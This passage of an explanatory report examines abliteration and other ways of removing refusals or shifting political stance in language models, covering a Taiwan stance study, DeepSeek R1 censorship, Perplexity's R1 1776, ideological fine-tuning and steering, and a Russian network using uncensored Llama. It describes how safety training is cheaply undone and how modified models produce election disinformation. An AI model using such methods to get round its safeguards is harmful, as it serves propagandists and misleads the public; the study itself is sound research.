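Some of the best open-weight models come from China, where the rules for public AI services forbid content that undermines national unity. A Taiwanese user might reasonably install an uncensored version of such a model and expect it to describe Taiwan without Beijing's framing. Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament who also teaches at National Taiwan University, tested whether it would.

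The test used Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American chip company NVIDIA, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from Alibaba's Qwen family. It included the original version of each model and an abliterated version that somebody else had made. Within each pair, only the weights differed.

Each model judged 22 pairs of statements. One statement in a pair matched the position of the Republic of China (ROC), Taiwan's formal name, and the other matched that of the People's Republic of China (PRC). For example, one pair set "Taiwan is not under the jurisdiction of the People's Republic of China" against "Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic of China". Sixteen pairs were about Taiwan's status, and three were about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The other three were controls about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

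The models received every statement in English, in the Traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and in the Simplified characters used in mainland China. Ko produced the Simplified version by converting the Traditional one character by character, which changed the script but not the wording.

The score for a pair is the probability that the model answers "yes" to the ROC statement minus the probability that it answers "yes" to the PRC statement. Averaging over pairs gives an index from −1 to +1. A model at +1 always accepts the ROC side and rejects the PRC side, a model at −1 does the reverse, and a model at 0 doesn't separate them. The subtraction means that a model can't raise its score just by saying yes more often. These are the results for the 16 pairs on Taiwan's status:

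| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, abliterated | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, abliterated | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen, abliterated, with a short system prompt | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 |

Abliteration moved Bolt's scores by at most 0.06, close to the result for the pure refusal direction in the toy example. It moved Qwen's scores by 0.21 to 0.34, and on the three pairs about 1989 they moved further, from about zero to between +0.42 and +0.67. The models also answered 27 open questions, three times in each script. The original Qwen refused in 23 of its 27 answers about 1989, and the abliterated version never refused. So abliteration changed Qwen politically. Ko explains that Qwen's developer had trained some of its official messaging together with its refusals,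 in which case removing the refusals would also remove part of the messaging.

But Qwen kept the PRC's position on the main point, Taiwan's status. The abliterated version accepted "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China" with a probability of 77% in Traditional characters, 98% in Simplified and 80% in English, compared with 92%, 100% and 90% for the original. A stock phrase about Taiwan being an inalienable part of China appeared in 166 of the original's 243 open answers and in 115 of the abliterated version's. In Simplified characters, the abliterated Qwen leaned towards accepting both that the events of 1989 were a counter-revolutionary riot (60%) and that they were a peaceful pro-democracy movement (67%). This looks more like a mixture of things the model had learned than an honest opinion that the refusals had been hiding.

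Ko's pilot study seemed to show that refusal training had hidden a pro-Beijing stance in Bolt and that abliteration had exposed it. Each model in the pilot answered 15 questions once, and the abliterated Bolt switched to "yes" when Ko asked in Traditional Chinese whether Taiwan is part of the PRC. The full study didn't support this interpretation. The original Bolt had a 42% chance of saying yes to that wording, and the edit raised it to 60%. But the edit also raised the chance that Bolt would call Taiwan a country, from 22% to 51%. It had made the model more agreeable in general. People who post a single striking answer from an uncensored model as proof of what it "really thinks" may be making the same mistake.

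The study has several weaknesses. It tested only two models, with one abliterated version of each. Both models were heavily compressed to roughly two bits per weight, and compression may affect a model's stance as well as the edit. Bolt is a poor test of abliteration because the original refused only once in 243 open answers, and the edit's maker says the edit only partly took effect in some parts of the model. An AI assistant ran the experiments and wrote the first drafts under Ko's direction, and human raters have not yet scored the open answers.

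Ko's political office matters most for the choice of what counts as +1. He states that the ROC side of each pair is his own position, so a score of +1 means agreement with that position, not neutrality. The comparison between an original model and its edited version depends much less on this choice, because both versions judged the same statements. Ko also criticises the scoring rules of his own earlier benchmark, under which a model could fail just for reporting what Beijing claims.

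### What moved the answers more than the edit

The script of the question affected Bolt much more than abliteration did. The original Bolt accepted the statement that Taiwan is part of the PRC with a probability of 91% in Simplified Chinese, 6% in Traditional Chinese and 3% in English. All four models scored at least +0.92 on the control pairs in every script, so they had no general difficulty with Simplified Chinese.

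The likely explanation is that the script acts as a cue for what kind of text the model should continue. Most writing about Taiwan in Simplified characters comes from the mainland. Ko searched a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that those mentioning Taiwan used the PRC's terms 3.7 times as often in Simplified characters as in Traditional. This is only indirect evidence, because the sample comes from a public collection and not from either model's training data. If a model picks up a stance from millions of passages, that stance would be hard to remove by editing out one direction. When Ko tried such a method on Bolt, the gap between scripts barely changed.

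When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and named the PRC in full, every model's average score rose by 0.10 to 0.33. For Bolt, this change in wording had a larger effect than abliteration.

The largest change came from a four-sentence system prompt. It told the abliterated Qwen that it was assisting a user in Taiwan, stated the ROC's position on sovereignty as fact, and allowed it to explain Beijing's claims but not to assert them. Scores rose to between +0.93 and +0.97. As Ko points out, the prompt contains the facts that the statements test, so the result shows how readily the model follows context. A prompt asserting the opposite would presumably work as well.

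This is the study's most direct evidence on range. The edit left much of Qwen's default stance in place, but a user who stated another position got answers that matched it. It's less clear that abliteration made this possible, because Ko didn't give the original Qwen the same prompt. The original already answered the yes-or-no questions about Taiwan, so it might have followed the prompt with its refusals intact. On 1989, the edit probably did widen the range, since the original refused most open questions and a system prompt may not be enough to get past that. Even a model that accepts a position in a yes-or-no answer may still argue it weakly in an essay or a speech.

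Ko also tried to edit stance directly, by adding to Bolt's internal activity a direction that separates pro-ROC from pro-PRC answers. On eight new pairs of statements, this raised the scores by 0.04 to 0.06. Subtracting the direction lowered them by 0.07 to 0.11, partly because they were already high and had more room to fall. People can therefore shift a model's stance by editing its internal activity, but this edit gave much weaker control over stance than abliteration gives over refusal. Retraining is a stronger way to give a model a particular ideology.

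### DeepSeek's censorship is mostly not refusal

How much removing refusals can do for a censored model depends on how much of the censorship consists of refusals. It seems to do very little for DeepSeek's R1. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three other models treated as harmless. R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of these cases and gave a stock reply favourable to China in the other 97.3%. For example, R1's reply to a question about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement was that Taiwan has always been an inalienable part of China and that reunification will surely come.

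Removing only the refusals would fix about 270 of those 10,030 answers. An actual edit might fix more, because abliteration removed some of Qwen's stock phrases along with its refusals, and R1's slogans might be linked to its refusals in the same way. Still, a user who counted only refusals would conclude that R1 censors almost nothing.

The censorship also depended on the language and the task. When Naseh and colleagues translated the questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. When they asked it to summarize or translate articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, they found no sign of censorship. R1 seems to have learned to give stock answers to direct questions on certain topics, but not to censor its responses in other tasks.

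Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for a subtler kind of suppression, in which a topic appears in the reasoning R1 writes before answering but not in the answer itself. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. For 12 topics (1.9%), the service returned an error or a blank. For another 72 (about 11%), the reasoning dealt with the topic but the answer contained none of the topic's key terms. Neither happened on 20 topics unconnected with China.

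By this measure, refusals made up one in seven suppressed topics. The measure is crude, since an answer can discuss a topic without repeating its key terms. Qiu and colleagues also used DeepSeek's own online service, so some of the errors probably came from filters outside the model. Their counts also differ in kind from those of Naseh and colleagues, who counted stock replies that often stay on topic and would pass a key-term test. But both teams found that outright refusal was the less common way for R1 to withhold information.

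*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* compares several ways of getting truthful answers from censored models. Most of them helped, but abliteration was not among the three that worked best.

### R1 1776 and the replacement of answers

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released its own version of R1, named R1 1776 after the year of American independence. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release* quotes the company's promise of "uncensored, unbiased, and factual information".

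*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Perplexity retrained R1. Human experts identified around 300 topics that China censors, and the company gathered 40,000 prompts on them in several languages. It then trained R1 on selected pairs of questions and answers. These new answers could replace the model's slogans as well as its refusals, whereas abliteration adds no information and leaves a model to answer with what it has already learned.

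The method also gives more power to whoever does the uncensoring, because they choose the answers and therefore the model's stance. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that Perplexity did not disclose where its answers came from. Those answers may well have been accurate, but a user can't tell from the label "uncensored" whether a company has removed a government's slant or replaced it with another.

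Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples, with human and AI judges looking for evasive or overly sanitised answers. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the model, also reports that its mathematics and reasoning were on a par with R1's. A test for evasion does not measure whether the answers are true or balanced.

Three outside tests give a mixed picture.

- Naseh and colleagues put all of their 10,030 questions to R1 1776, and it censored none of them.
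- *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion parameters, resisted censorship, but that a compressed copy of it gave refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's position.
- A developer known as xlr8harder found that R1 1776 refused a high number of requests when he put them in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*.

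These results are compatible, because Naseh and colleagues asked their questions in English and used Perplexity's own service. The retraining seems to have worked well under those conditions and less well outside them. xlr8harder suspected that the retraining hadn't fully carried over to Chinese, where much of the text that models learn from is censored. However, he had used an AI model to translate his questions and couldn't check the translations.

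The result for the compressed copy may matter more in practice, because most people can't run a large model at full size. 10a Labs found more than twice as many compressed copies of uncensored models as originals. If compression can bring back some of what retraining removed, a person who downloads a compressed copy of an uncensored model may not get what its maker tested. The evidence comes from only one model, but it's a reason to test the copies people use.

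Naseh and colleagues also compared the accuracy of R1 1776's answers to 600 of their questions with that of answers from the original R1, which they had induced to answer by other means. Two AI judges chose the more factually accurate answer for each question. One chose the original R1's answer 58% of the time and the other 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a democratic manifesto, but one of the judges found both claims false.

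The researchers had an interest in the result, because they were comparing Perplexity's model with their own method, and no human expert checked the judges. But if the comparison is right, the original R1 already contained a good deal of knowledge about the topics it refused to discuss, and training it to answer questions about them made it somewhat less accurate.

### Left and right

Outside China, most complaints about political bias in chatbots are that they lean left. Whether removing refusals would help depends on where the lean comes from. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

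The study tested 11 models on 89 political statements from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, and the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. Each statement had three versions, one of which expressed the opposite view, and the models were asked about it in ten different ways. This produced 88,110 responses.

Each model's left-wing figure is the share of left-wing statements it agreed with minus the share it disagreed with, and its right-wing figure is the same calculation for right-wing statements. The overall score is the right-wing figure minus the left-wing figure, divided by two, so it runs from −1 (entirely left) to +1 (entirely right). For example, a hypothetical model that agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% has a left-wing figure of 0.5. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, its right-wing figure is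 −0.3, and its overall score is (−0.3 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.4.

The base models all scored around zero. In each of the three open-weight families (Falcon, Llama and Mistral), the instruction-tuned versions scored further left. Even the most biased models were only about halfway to the left end of the scale, and GPT-4, one of the two closed models in the study, was fairly close to the centre.

A model can score zero without being neutral, either by agreeing with every statement, left or right, or by giving inconsistent answers. The base models' scores therefore don't show that developers add a slant to a neutral model. The scores were also very uncertain and depended heavily on the wording. One Llama base model came out moderately left with one way of asking and far to the right with another. "No stable position" may describe these models better than "neutral". The models date from 2023 and early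 2024, and developers may have changed their training since then.

If instruction tuning produces a model's political lean, that lean is in the answers the model learned to give, and abliteration leaves nearly all of that learning in place. Abliterating a left-leaning model will therefore probably produce a left-leaning model that refuses less. Ko's statements all concern China or serve as controls, so they don't test this directly. An inexpensive direct test would compare original models with their abliterated versions on questions about taxes, abortion or immigration.

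Work on the big commercial models also suggests that how often a model refuses is a poor guide to its political stance. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), Meta's independent Oversight Board asked such models whether people should support or protest against various governments and leaders. The models refused about equally often for governments that permit free speech and governments that restrict it. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, and more likely to say that people should not protest against the restrictive ones, perhaps because protest there is dangerous.

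Refusals did differ when models were asked to criticise governments. Fortune (2026) reports that, in the Board's research, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were more than twice as likely to refuse if the country restricts political speech. Removing refusals from a model that behaved this way might well produce more criticism of such governments, even if its opinions about protest stayed the same.

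Fortune also describes a study in *Nature* which found that material from Chinese state media gets into models' training data and can influence their answers about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American, gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. This fits Ko's finding on scripts and means a model can pick up a government's slant without its developer intending it.

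### Willingness, stance and knowledge

Removing refusals makes models more willing to comply, as its makers promise. The modified models that Sokhansanj tested complied with most unsafe requests. The preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that those requests included election disinformation, and that some modified models with 14 billion parameters did as well as others with 70 billion. A person who wants false claims about an election can therefore get them from a model small enough to run on a good home computer. The model's own stance hardly matters in this case, because the request already states the position. The same is true for the user who wanted a speech praising the armed movement, so the substitution argument's assumption about what an altered model will say seems sound in her case.

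Removing refusals does not help people who want a model with a different default stance. Suppose a user is tired of what he sees as ChatGPT's progressive slant and downloads an abliterated model to get straight answers. When he asks about an immigration bill without specifying a view, he gets whatever stance pretraining and instruction tuning left in the model, with fewer refusals and possibly a greater tendency to agree with him. If he trusts the answer more because the model is labeled "uncensored", he may be worse off. A short instruction would probably shift the model's stance, as it did with Qwen. But OpenAI's written policy would have let him give ChatGPT much the same instruction, so for most political requests the download adds little to the range of views he can get.

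A model's knowledge also limits what removing refusals can achieve. Some censored models have learned more than their answers show. R1's reasoning covered topics that its answers left out, and the original model could describe them fairly accurately once researchers got it to answer. Removing refusals from such a model can reveal real information, but it cannot recover facts that were missing from the training text. If a developer filtered an event out of the pretraining data, the model could answer every question about it without refusing, but it would have no accurate information to give. Someone would then have to teach the model the missing facts, and would have to decide what those facts are.

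## How easily models can be retrained towards an ideology

Removing a model's refusals mostly leaves its political outlook unchanged, so anyone who wants a different outlook has to change the model's answers. Perplexity did this to R1 by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that express the outlook. Ko did it to Qwen by prompting, which puts a description or examples of the outlook in the text the model receives. A third method, steering, alters the model's internal activity while it runs. These methods differ in cost and in how far the change spreads beyond the intended topic. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for a closed model.

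### Early partisan models

In 2022 the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model, on about three and a half years of posts from the politics board of the forum 4chan. The resulting model, GPT-4chan, imitated the board's users, including their slurs, and he used bots to post thousands of its messages there.

In early 2023, David Rozado, who studies political bias in AI, fine-tuned one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models to give conservative answers. The result, RightWingGPT, is one of the best-known partisan models. It required relatively little text, and Rozado put the computing cost at under $300. Because GPT-3's weights were not public, he used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.

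A partisan label doesn't guarantee partisan answers, as Gab's Arya showed by often leaning left despite its conservative branding.

### Two hundred answers about economics

Kilcher and Rozado trained their models on openly political text. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested the effect of narrow, respectable training data. They prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to each of 200 economics questions. For example, the right-leaning answer to a question about the best tax base is to tax consumption, on the grounds that taxes on capital discourage investment, while the left-leaning answer is to tax capital income and wealth. All the answers are in dry academic prose, stay on economics and pass content moderation. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model, on each set of answers.

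Graham and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models about subjects that were not in the training data, and had GPT-4.1 score each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift on a question is the fine-tuned model's average score minus the original model's. If the original averages 0.55 and the fine-tuned model 0.30, the shift is −0.25, a move to the right. They define breadth as the range of subjects on which the average shift is reliably different from zero.

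Both partisan models shifted on all ten ideological subjects, which included health, education and history before 1900. The right-leaning model moved by −0.32 on criminal justice and the left-leaning one by 0.20. The shifts were −0.25 and 0.17 on the environment, and −0.13 and 0.20 on cultural taste. Neither model changed much on control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Their scores on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so a customer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the ideological shift.

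The pattern also appeared in a test that didn't use a language model to grade the answers, since a grader may have its own political slant. When the models had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option on 159 questions, the left-trained model chose the left option 84% of the time, the balanced one 60% and the right-trained one 23%. On an outside set of American opinion-survey questions, the models moved only slightly in the expected directions.

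Training data that isn't about politics can also shift a model's politics. Fifty answers in the style of a human-resources consultant, which tended to attribute workplace problems to systemic unfairness, moved GPT-4.1 left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics data did. A company that wanted only an HR assistant could cause this shift by accident. One hundred short answers from someone who prefers country music to hip-hop moved the model right on criminal justice almost as far as the right-leaning economics data did.

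### When the answers became extreme

Some of the models went well beyond ordinary partisanship. Graham and colleagues asked each model eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [a group or topic]?", 20 times each. GPT-4.1 then labeled each answer as extreme or not. The original and balanced models gave no extreme answers, and 1% of the left-leaning economics model's answers were extreme. The figure was 28% for the right-leaning economics model, with a wide margin of error (7% to 48%), and 51% for the country-music model.

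Style mattered as well as content. When the right-leaning economics answers had an ordinary chatbot's tone instead of an academic one, the rate fell from 28% to 2%. Graham and colleagues think the model partly infers what kind of person would write the training answers and responds as that person would on other subjects. This would explain how a preference for Johnny Cash could affect answers about immigrants.

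The evidence of left-wing extremism is weaker. When a user asked for the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning model generated an argument that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. This answer may reflect compliance with the request more than a tendency to endorse violence.

Another result suggests that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data has no slant. On 85 questions about far-right ideas, many of them written to draw out extreme answers, the original model scored 0.09 for extremity on a scale from 0 to 1. The right-leaning economics model and the balanced model both scored 0.28. Fine-tuning meant only to change a model's stance may therefore also remove some of its refusals.

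### A closed model can still be movable

OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 for Graham and colleagues on its own servers, using data they supplied, and never gave them the weights. Outsiders can therefore change the outlook of at least some closed models, as well as open ones.

In this study, the closed model, GPT-4.1, moved further than Google's open-weight Gemma 3. Right-leaning economics data shifted GPT-4.1 by −0.19 on average and Gemma by −0.04, while left-leaning data shifted them by 0.17 and 0.09. Balanced data moved Gemma by −0.06, slightly further right than the right-leaning data did. These results don't show that open models are harder to move, because the researchers tested only one, with a different training set-up, and longer training increased its shifts.

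The training runs were also very small. The main economics models each took about 183,000 tokens, counting repeated passes through the data, and the country-music model took about 19,400. Fine-tuning services usually charge by the token, so at an assumed price of $25 per million, each economics model would cost less than $5 to train and the country-music model about 50 cents. Qi and colleagues reported a similarly low cost in 2023 for undoing GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training.

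Fine-tuning through OpenAI still weakens the company's limits less than publishing the weights would. The customer gets a private version of GPT-4.1, and ChatGPT doesn't change for anyone else. OpenAI can filter and log that version's output and can shut it down. Its written policy also lets a business openly ask for a particular perspective, so a right-leaning economics assistant isn't necessarily a breach. It is more worrying if an assistant volunteers extreme views on other subjects, or if its users don't know about its slant.

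### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

Restricting fine-tuning would achieve little if a prompt had the same effect as fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues tested this by putting five of the training examples into the original model's prompt (few-shot prompting). They call the shift from fine-tuning minus the shift from prompting "amplification". For example, if prompting moves a model by −0.05 and fine-tuning moves it by −0.25, the amplification is −0.20.

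On new questions about economics there was hardly any. The right-leaning model moved by −0.23 with fine-tuning and −0.22 with prompting, and the left-leaning one by 0.26 and 0.22. The results on other subjects were less even. (The fine-tuned figures come from a separate run, so they differ slightly from those above.)

| Subject | Right, fine-tuned | Right, prompted | Left, fine-tuned | Left, prompted |
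|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Environment | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Cultural taste | −0.11 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.15 |

Across all ten subjects, prompting reproduced more than three-quarters of the left-leaning model's average shift but only about a twentieth of the right-leaning model's. On criminal justice, prompting with right-leaning examples moved the answers slightly to the left. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning can override safety training where prompting can't, which would fit their finding that the gap is largest for the most extreme answers. It is less clear why safety training would affect ordinary conservative answers about prisons.

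Fine-tuning also did better than prompting on some open models. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tried to make three small models, Phi-2, Mistral and Llama-3, express each of five American political positions, from progressive left to conservative right. They placed 447 politicians on this scale according to the bills each had sponsored, then trained the models on examples made from the politicians' statements, as well as on party manifestos and bills. A single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory was enough for the training.

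One measure was the Political Compass, whose 62 statements place a person from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). With prompts alone, the progressive-left versions were on average 2.4 points to the left of the centrist ones. After fine-tuning, the difference was 7.4 points, but neighbouring positions, such as right-wing and conservative-right, still didn't differ significantly. On one task, fine-tuning made some of Llama-3's results worse. Adding a prompt to a fine-tuned model made little further difference.

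Paschalides and colleagues also asked the models whether they would co-sponsor 1,000 real bills, and compared their choices with those of members of Congress. They report that fine-tuning consistently did better than prompting, but the fine-tuned model came closer to the real politicians in only eight of 15 combinations of model and position, and the prompted one in seven. The models were also small, and small models may follow prompts less well than large ones.

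Prompts can work well for changing the political views that larger models express. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. With no persona, the largest Gemma took the right-leaning side on 29% of the economic statements in the Political Compass. When told to answer as a right-wing libertarian, it took that side on 85%. The smallest Gemma stayed at about 50%, the level expected by chance, whatever its instructions. Some personas failed even in large models. Large models told to be left-wing and authoritarian moved left on economics, but most of them chose the authoritarian side of social questions no more often than chance.

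A user who only wants one answer from another point of view can usually get it with a prompt. Fine-tuning is more useful to someone who wants to give other people a model that is slanted by default, because the slant stays in the weights and works without any visible instruction.

### Steering a model while it runs

Someone with access to a model's internal activity can shift its political stance without retraining it or changing the prompt. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues did this with LLaMA-3.1-8B in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025). They recorded the model's activity on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts and found the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that best distinguished the two. For each of these heads, they subtracted the average activity on conservative texts from the average on liberal texts. Adding some of this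 difference to the head's activity while the model generates an answer moves the answer to the left, and subtracting it moves the answer to the right.

In English, this moved the model's Political Compass score the intended way under all 11 wordings of the question. Directions calculated from English texts also worked to some extent in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which suggests that the model represents politics in partly the same way across languages.

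But steering could also damage the model's ability to answer. At medium strength, steering it to the left in Turkish raised the average number of unusable answers from less than one to about 33 of the 62. Steering it to the right in Romanian raised the number from about three to 26. English and Slovenian answers were almost unaffected at that strength. A political score is hard to interpret when about half the answers are unusable.

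The evidence for steering is weaker than the evidence for fine-tuning, because Gurgurov and colleagues steered only one model, and Ko's attempt to edit stance directly in another had a much smaller effect. Steering is the only method that outsiders can use on open models but not on closed ones, since they can't access a closed model's internal activity unless the developer lets them.

### How far political tests can be trusted

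A model's score on a political quiz can change for reasons that have little to do with politics. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models on eight datasets, then collected almost 2,700 Political Compass results. Four of the datasets were political, such as news articles and voters' conversations with chatbots, and four were neutral, such as film reviews and mathematics problems.

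Training on neutral text changed the scores about as often as training on political text did. Both kinds changed Mistral's scores on every task. Training on summaries of scientific papers moved its economic score by 4.3 points, compared with 2.4 points for summaries of political news. Kamal and colleagues conclude that political content in the training data makes no particular difference to these scores.

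This finding doesn't necessarily contradict Graham and colleagues, because the two studies tested different things. Kamal and colleagues chose their political datasets for subject rather than slant, and the news articles came from left, right and centre. Their conclusion also concerns how often scores changed, not what they changed to, and models trained on political data often ended up with significantly different scores from those trained on neutral data. The study is good evidence that a changed score doesn't prove a changed ideology, but it doesn't show that partisan training fails.

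The scoring of the quiz may explain part of the result. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the scoring and found that a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores zero on the economic axis and 4.4 points towards authoritarian on the social one. If fine-tuning on scientific summaries made a left-leaning model's answers depend less on what the statements meant, the model would appear to move towards the economic centre without acquiring new views. Nobody has tested whether this happened to Mistral.

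Debevc and colleagues also measured how much the testing method affects scores by giving each model the quiz under 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other conditions. Changing the language alone often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Having a model write out its reasoning before choosing an option changed the results too. Claims about differences of a point or less, especially from a single run, therefore deserve little confidence.

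A score near the centre can also be misleading. Random answers average out to the centre, which is where the smallest Gemma landed. When the researchers told the largest Gemma to be a centrist, the share of economic statements on which it chose a "strongly" option fell from 61% to 21%, but it still took the left-leaning side on 64% of those statements, down from 71%. A developer looking only at the overall score might conclude that the instruction had removed the lean, when it had mostly made the answers milder.

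The finding that left- and right-leaning economics data move GPT-4.1 in opposite directions holds up fairly well against these criticisms. The two models moved apart in both written answers and forced choices, and the general effects of fine-tuning can't explain this because both models learned from the same questions in the same academic style. The size of each shift is less certain. The balanced data also moved GPT-4.1 to the right on criminal justice, by 0.11, so about a third of the right-leaning model's shift there may not have come from the slant of its training data.

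### What a fine-tuning service can check

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can inspect the data before training and the model afterwards. Checking the examples one at a time would probably have missed the slant in the economics data, because each answer was defensible. Looking at the whole set would show that all 200 answers lean the same way. But a free-market think tank or a trade union might have a good reason to want that slant, so a slanted dataset is a better reason to test the model than to reject the customer.

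Graham and colleagues propose few-shot prompting as a low-compute way to preview the effects of training. It would have worked fairly well for the left-leaning data. For the right-leaning data it would have been falsely reassuring, since on criminal justice the prompted model moved slightly left and the trained one moved far to the right.

Testing the finished model is more reliable. Before releasing the fine-tuned version, the company can put the same questions to it and the original, including questions on subjects the customer never mentioned. The eight open questions took only 160 answers per model and would have exposed the right-leaning economics model. The company could then block the model or warn the customer, who may not have wanted the side effect. However, these tests only detect shifts that someone thought to look for, a limitation that Graham and colleagues acknowledge in their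 own measure.

The company could also add general-purpose examples to the customer's data. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount, the right-leaning model differed significantly from the original on only two of the ten subjects. The left-leaning model still differed on all ten, but the differences were about half as large. Keeping the usual filters and logs running after release may help the company catch some of what the tests miss.

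None of these checks applies to someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model at home. This is a problem for Hartford's proposal that every group should add its own values to an open model, even when a group doesn't want to mislead anyone. A church that trained a model on its teaching about marriage might also change the model's answers about taxes or immigrants, and would find out only if someone asked the model about those subjects.

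## Who switches to modified open models, and what they lose

Propagandists have stronger reasons than a church to run a model where no company can watch them. How much a closed model's refusals hinder them depends on how many switch to another model and how well that model serves them. Nobody has measured how many switch, but researchers have documented a Russian network that very likely moved to modified open models, and OpenAI has described several similar operations that kept using ChatGPT.

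### CopyCop's own servers

CopyCop is a network of fake news websites that spreads pro-Russian stories. The security company Recorded Future identified it in March 2024. The company's report *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes how the network used language models at the time. The operators had a model translate and rewrite articles from real news organisations, with instructions to add a political slant for a particular audience. The network had just begun to gain traction, but with stories written by people rather than by a model.

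By September 2025 it was much larger. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts about 300 new websites since January, some in languages the network had never used before, such as Swahili. The company thinks that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. It also gives several pieces of evidence that the network now produces its text on its own servers, with uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3:

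- In February 2025, an article on one of the sites contained a leftover remark from the model that its knowledge ended in January 2023.
- At a roundtable in Moscow that January, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama. He also said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles on which to train Western models.
- In March, a web address linked to Dougan showed the login page of a program for chatting with self-hosted models.
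- Dougan told French television in June that he didn't rely on commercial AI services, and the footage showed a script that calls software for running models locally.
- The Washington Post and the US Treasury had already linked his servers to GRU money.

Recorded Future calls it "very likely" that the network uses self-hosted, uncensored models instead of commercial services, but it is less sure which ones. It says CopyCop is "potentially" using one of two versions of Llama, which it names mainly because they were the most popular uncensored ones. The date in the leftover remark doesn't quite match the March 2023 knowledge cutoff the company gives for that Llama model, although models often get this date wrong. The company also calls the underlying model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others. The exact model doesn't matter much here, because both candidates have only 8 billion parameters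 and can run on a good home computer.

It isn't clear that refusals drove CopyCop away from closed models. At the roundtable, Dougan complained that "right now there are no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news", and he blamed Western bias. He was objecting to the models' stance, which removing refusals leaves mostly unchanged. This would explain why he wanted TASS articles to train on. If he never trained a model on them, the network presumably still has to prompt for the slant, as it did in 2024. A network with GRU funding also has a reason to avoid any American company that could read its requests and close its accounts.

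### What CopyCop lost

Recorded Future says that using local, uncensored models is "likely a constraint" on the network's ability to produce content without giving itself away. One site's "exclusive" about planned Russian strikes on Ukrainian cities ended with a note from the model about how clear and concise its rewrite was. Other leftovers show that the operators struggled to get the model to return text in JSON, the fixed format their software needed. Recorded Future suggests that uncensoring a model can make it worse at following instructions.

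That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Small models make such mistakes even with their refusals intact, and nobody has compared CopyCop's model with an unmodified Llama on the same task. Recorded Future describes a "continued presence" of leftover AI text on the sites, so the problem may have started before the switch. Operators who don't read articles to the end before publishing them would probably publish ChatGPT's stray remarks too.

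CopyCop doesn't seem to have lost much reach. Recorded Future rates it on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, which measures how far an influence operation spreads from 1 to 6. CopyCop's stories routinely reach categories 3 and 4, and the network has reached category 5 in the past.

The AI text probably contributed little to this. Most of it is rewritten news, used as filler to make a fake outlet look real. The stories that spread usually rely on forged documents, deepfakes or interviews with invented whistleblowers, and sympathetic influencers do much of the spreading. Recorded Future found 35 new sites aimed at Americans in April 2025, and only six had carried the network's own stories or come up on social media, while the rest just republished news. A small model from 2024 can rewrite news well enough that the substitute is nearly as good as ChatGPT for this work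 (q is close to 1).

Running its own model meant that no AI company could cut off CopyCop's access, but it didn't hide the network. Recorded Future traced the new sites partly through shared servers, domain names registered in batches and throwaway email addresses, and an operation leaves these traces whichever model it uses.

### Operations that stayed with ChatGPT

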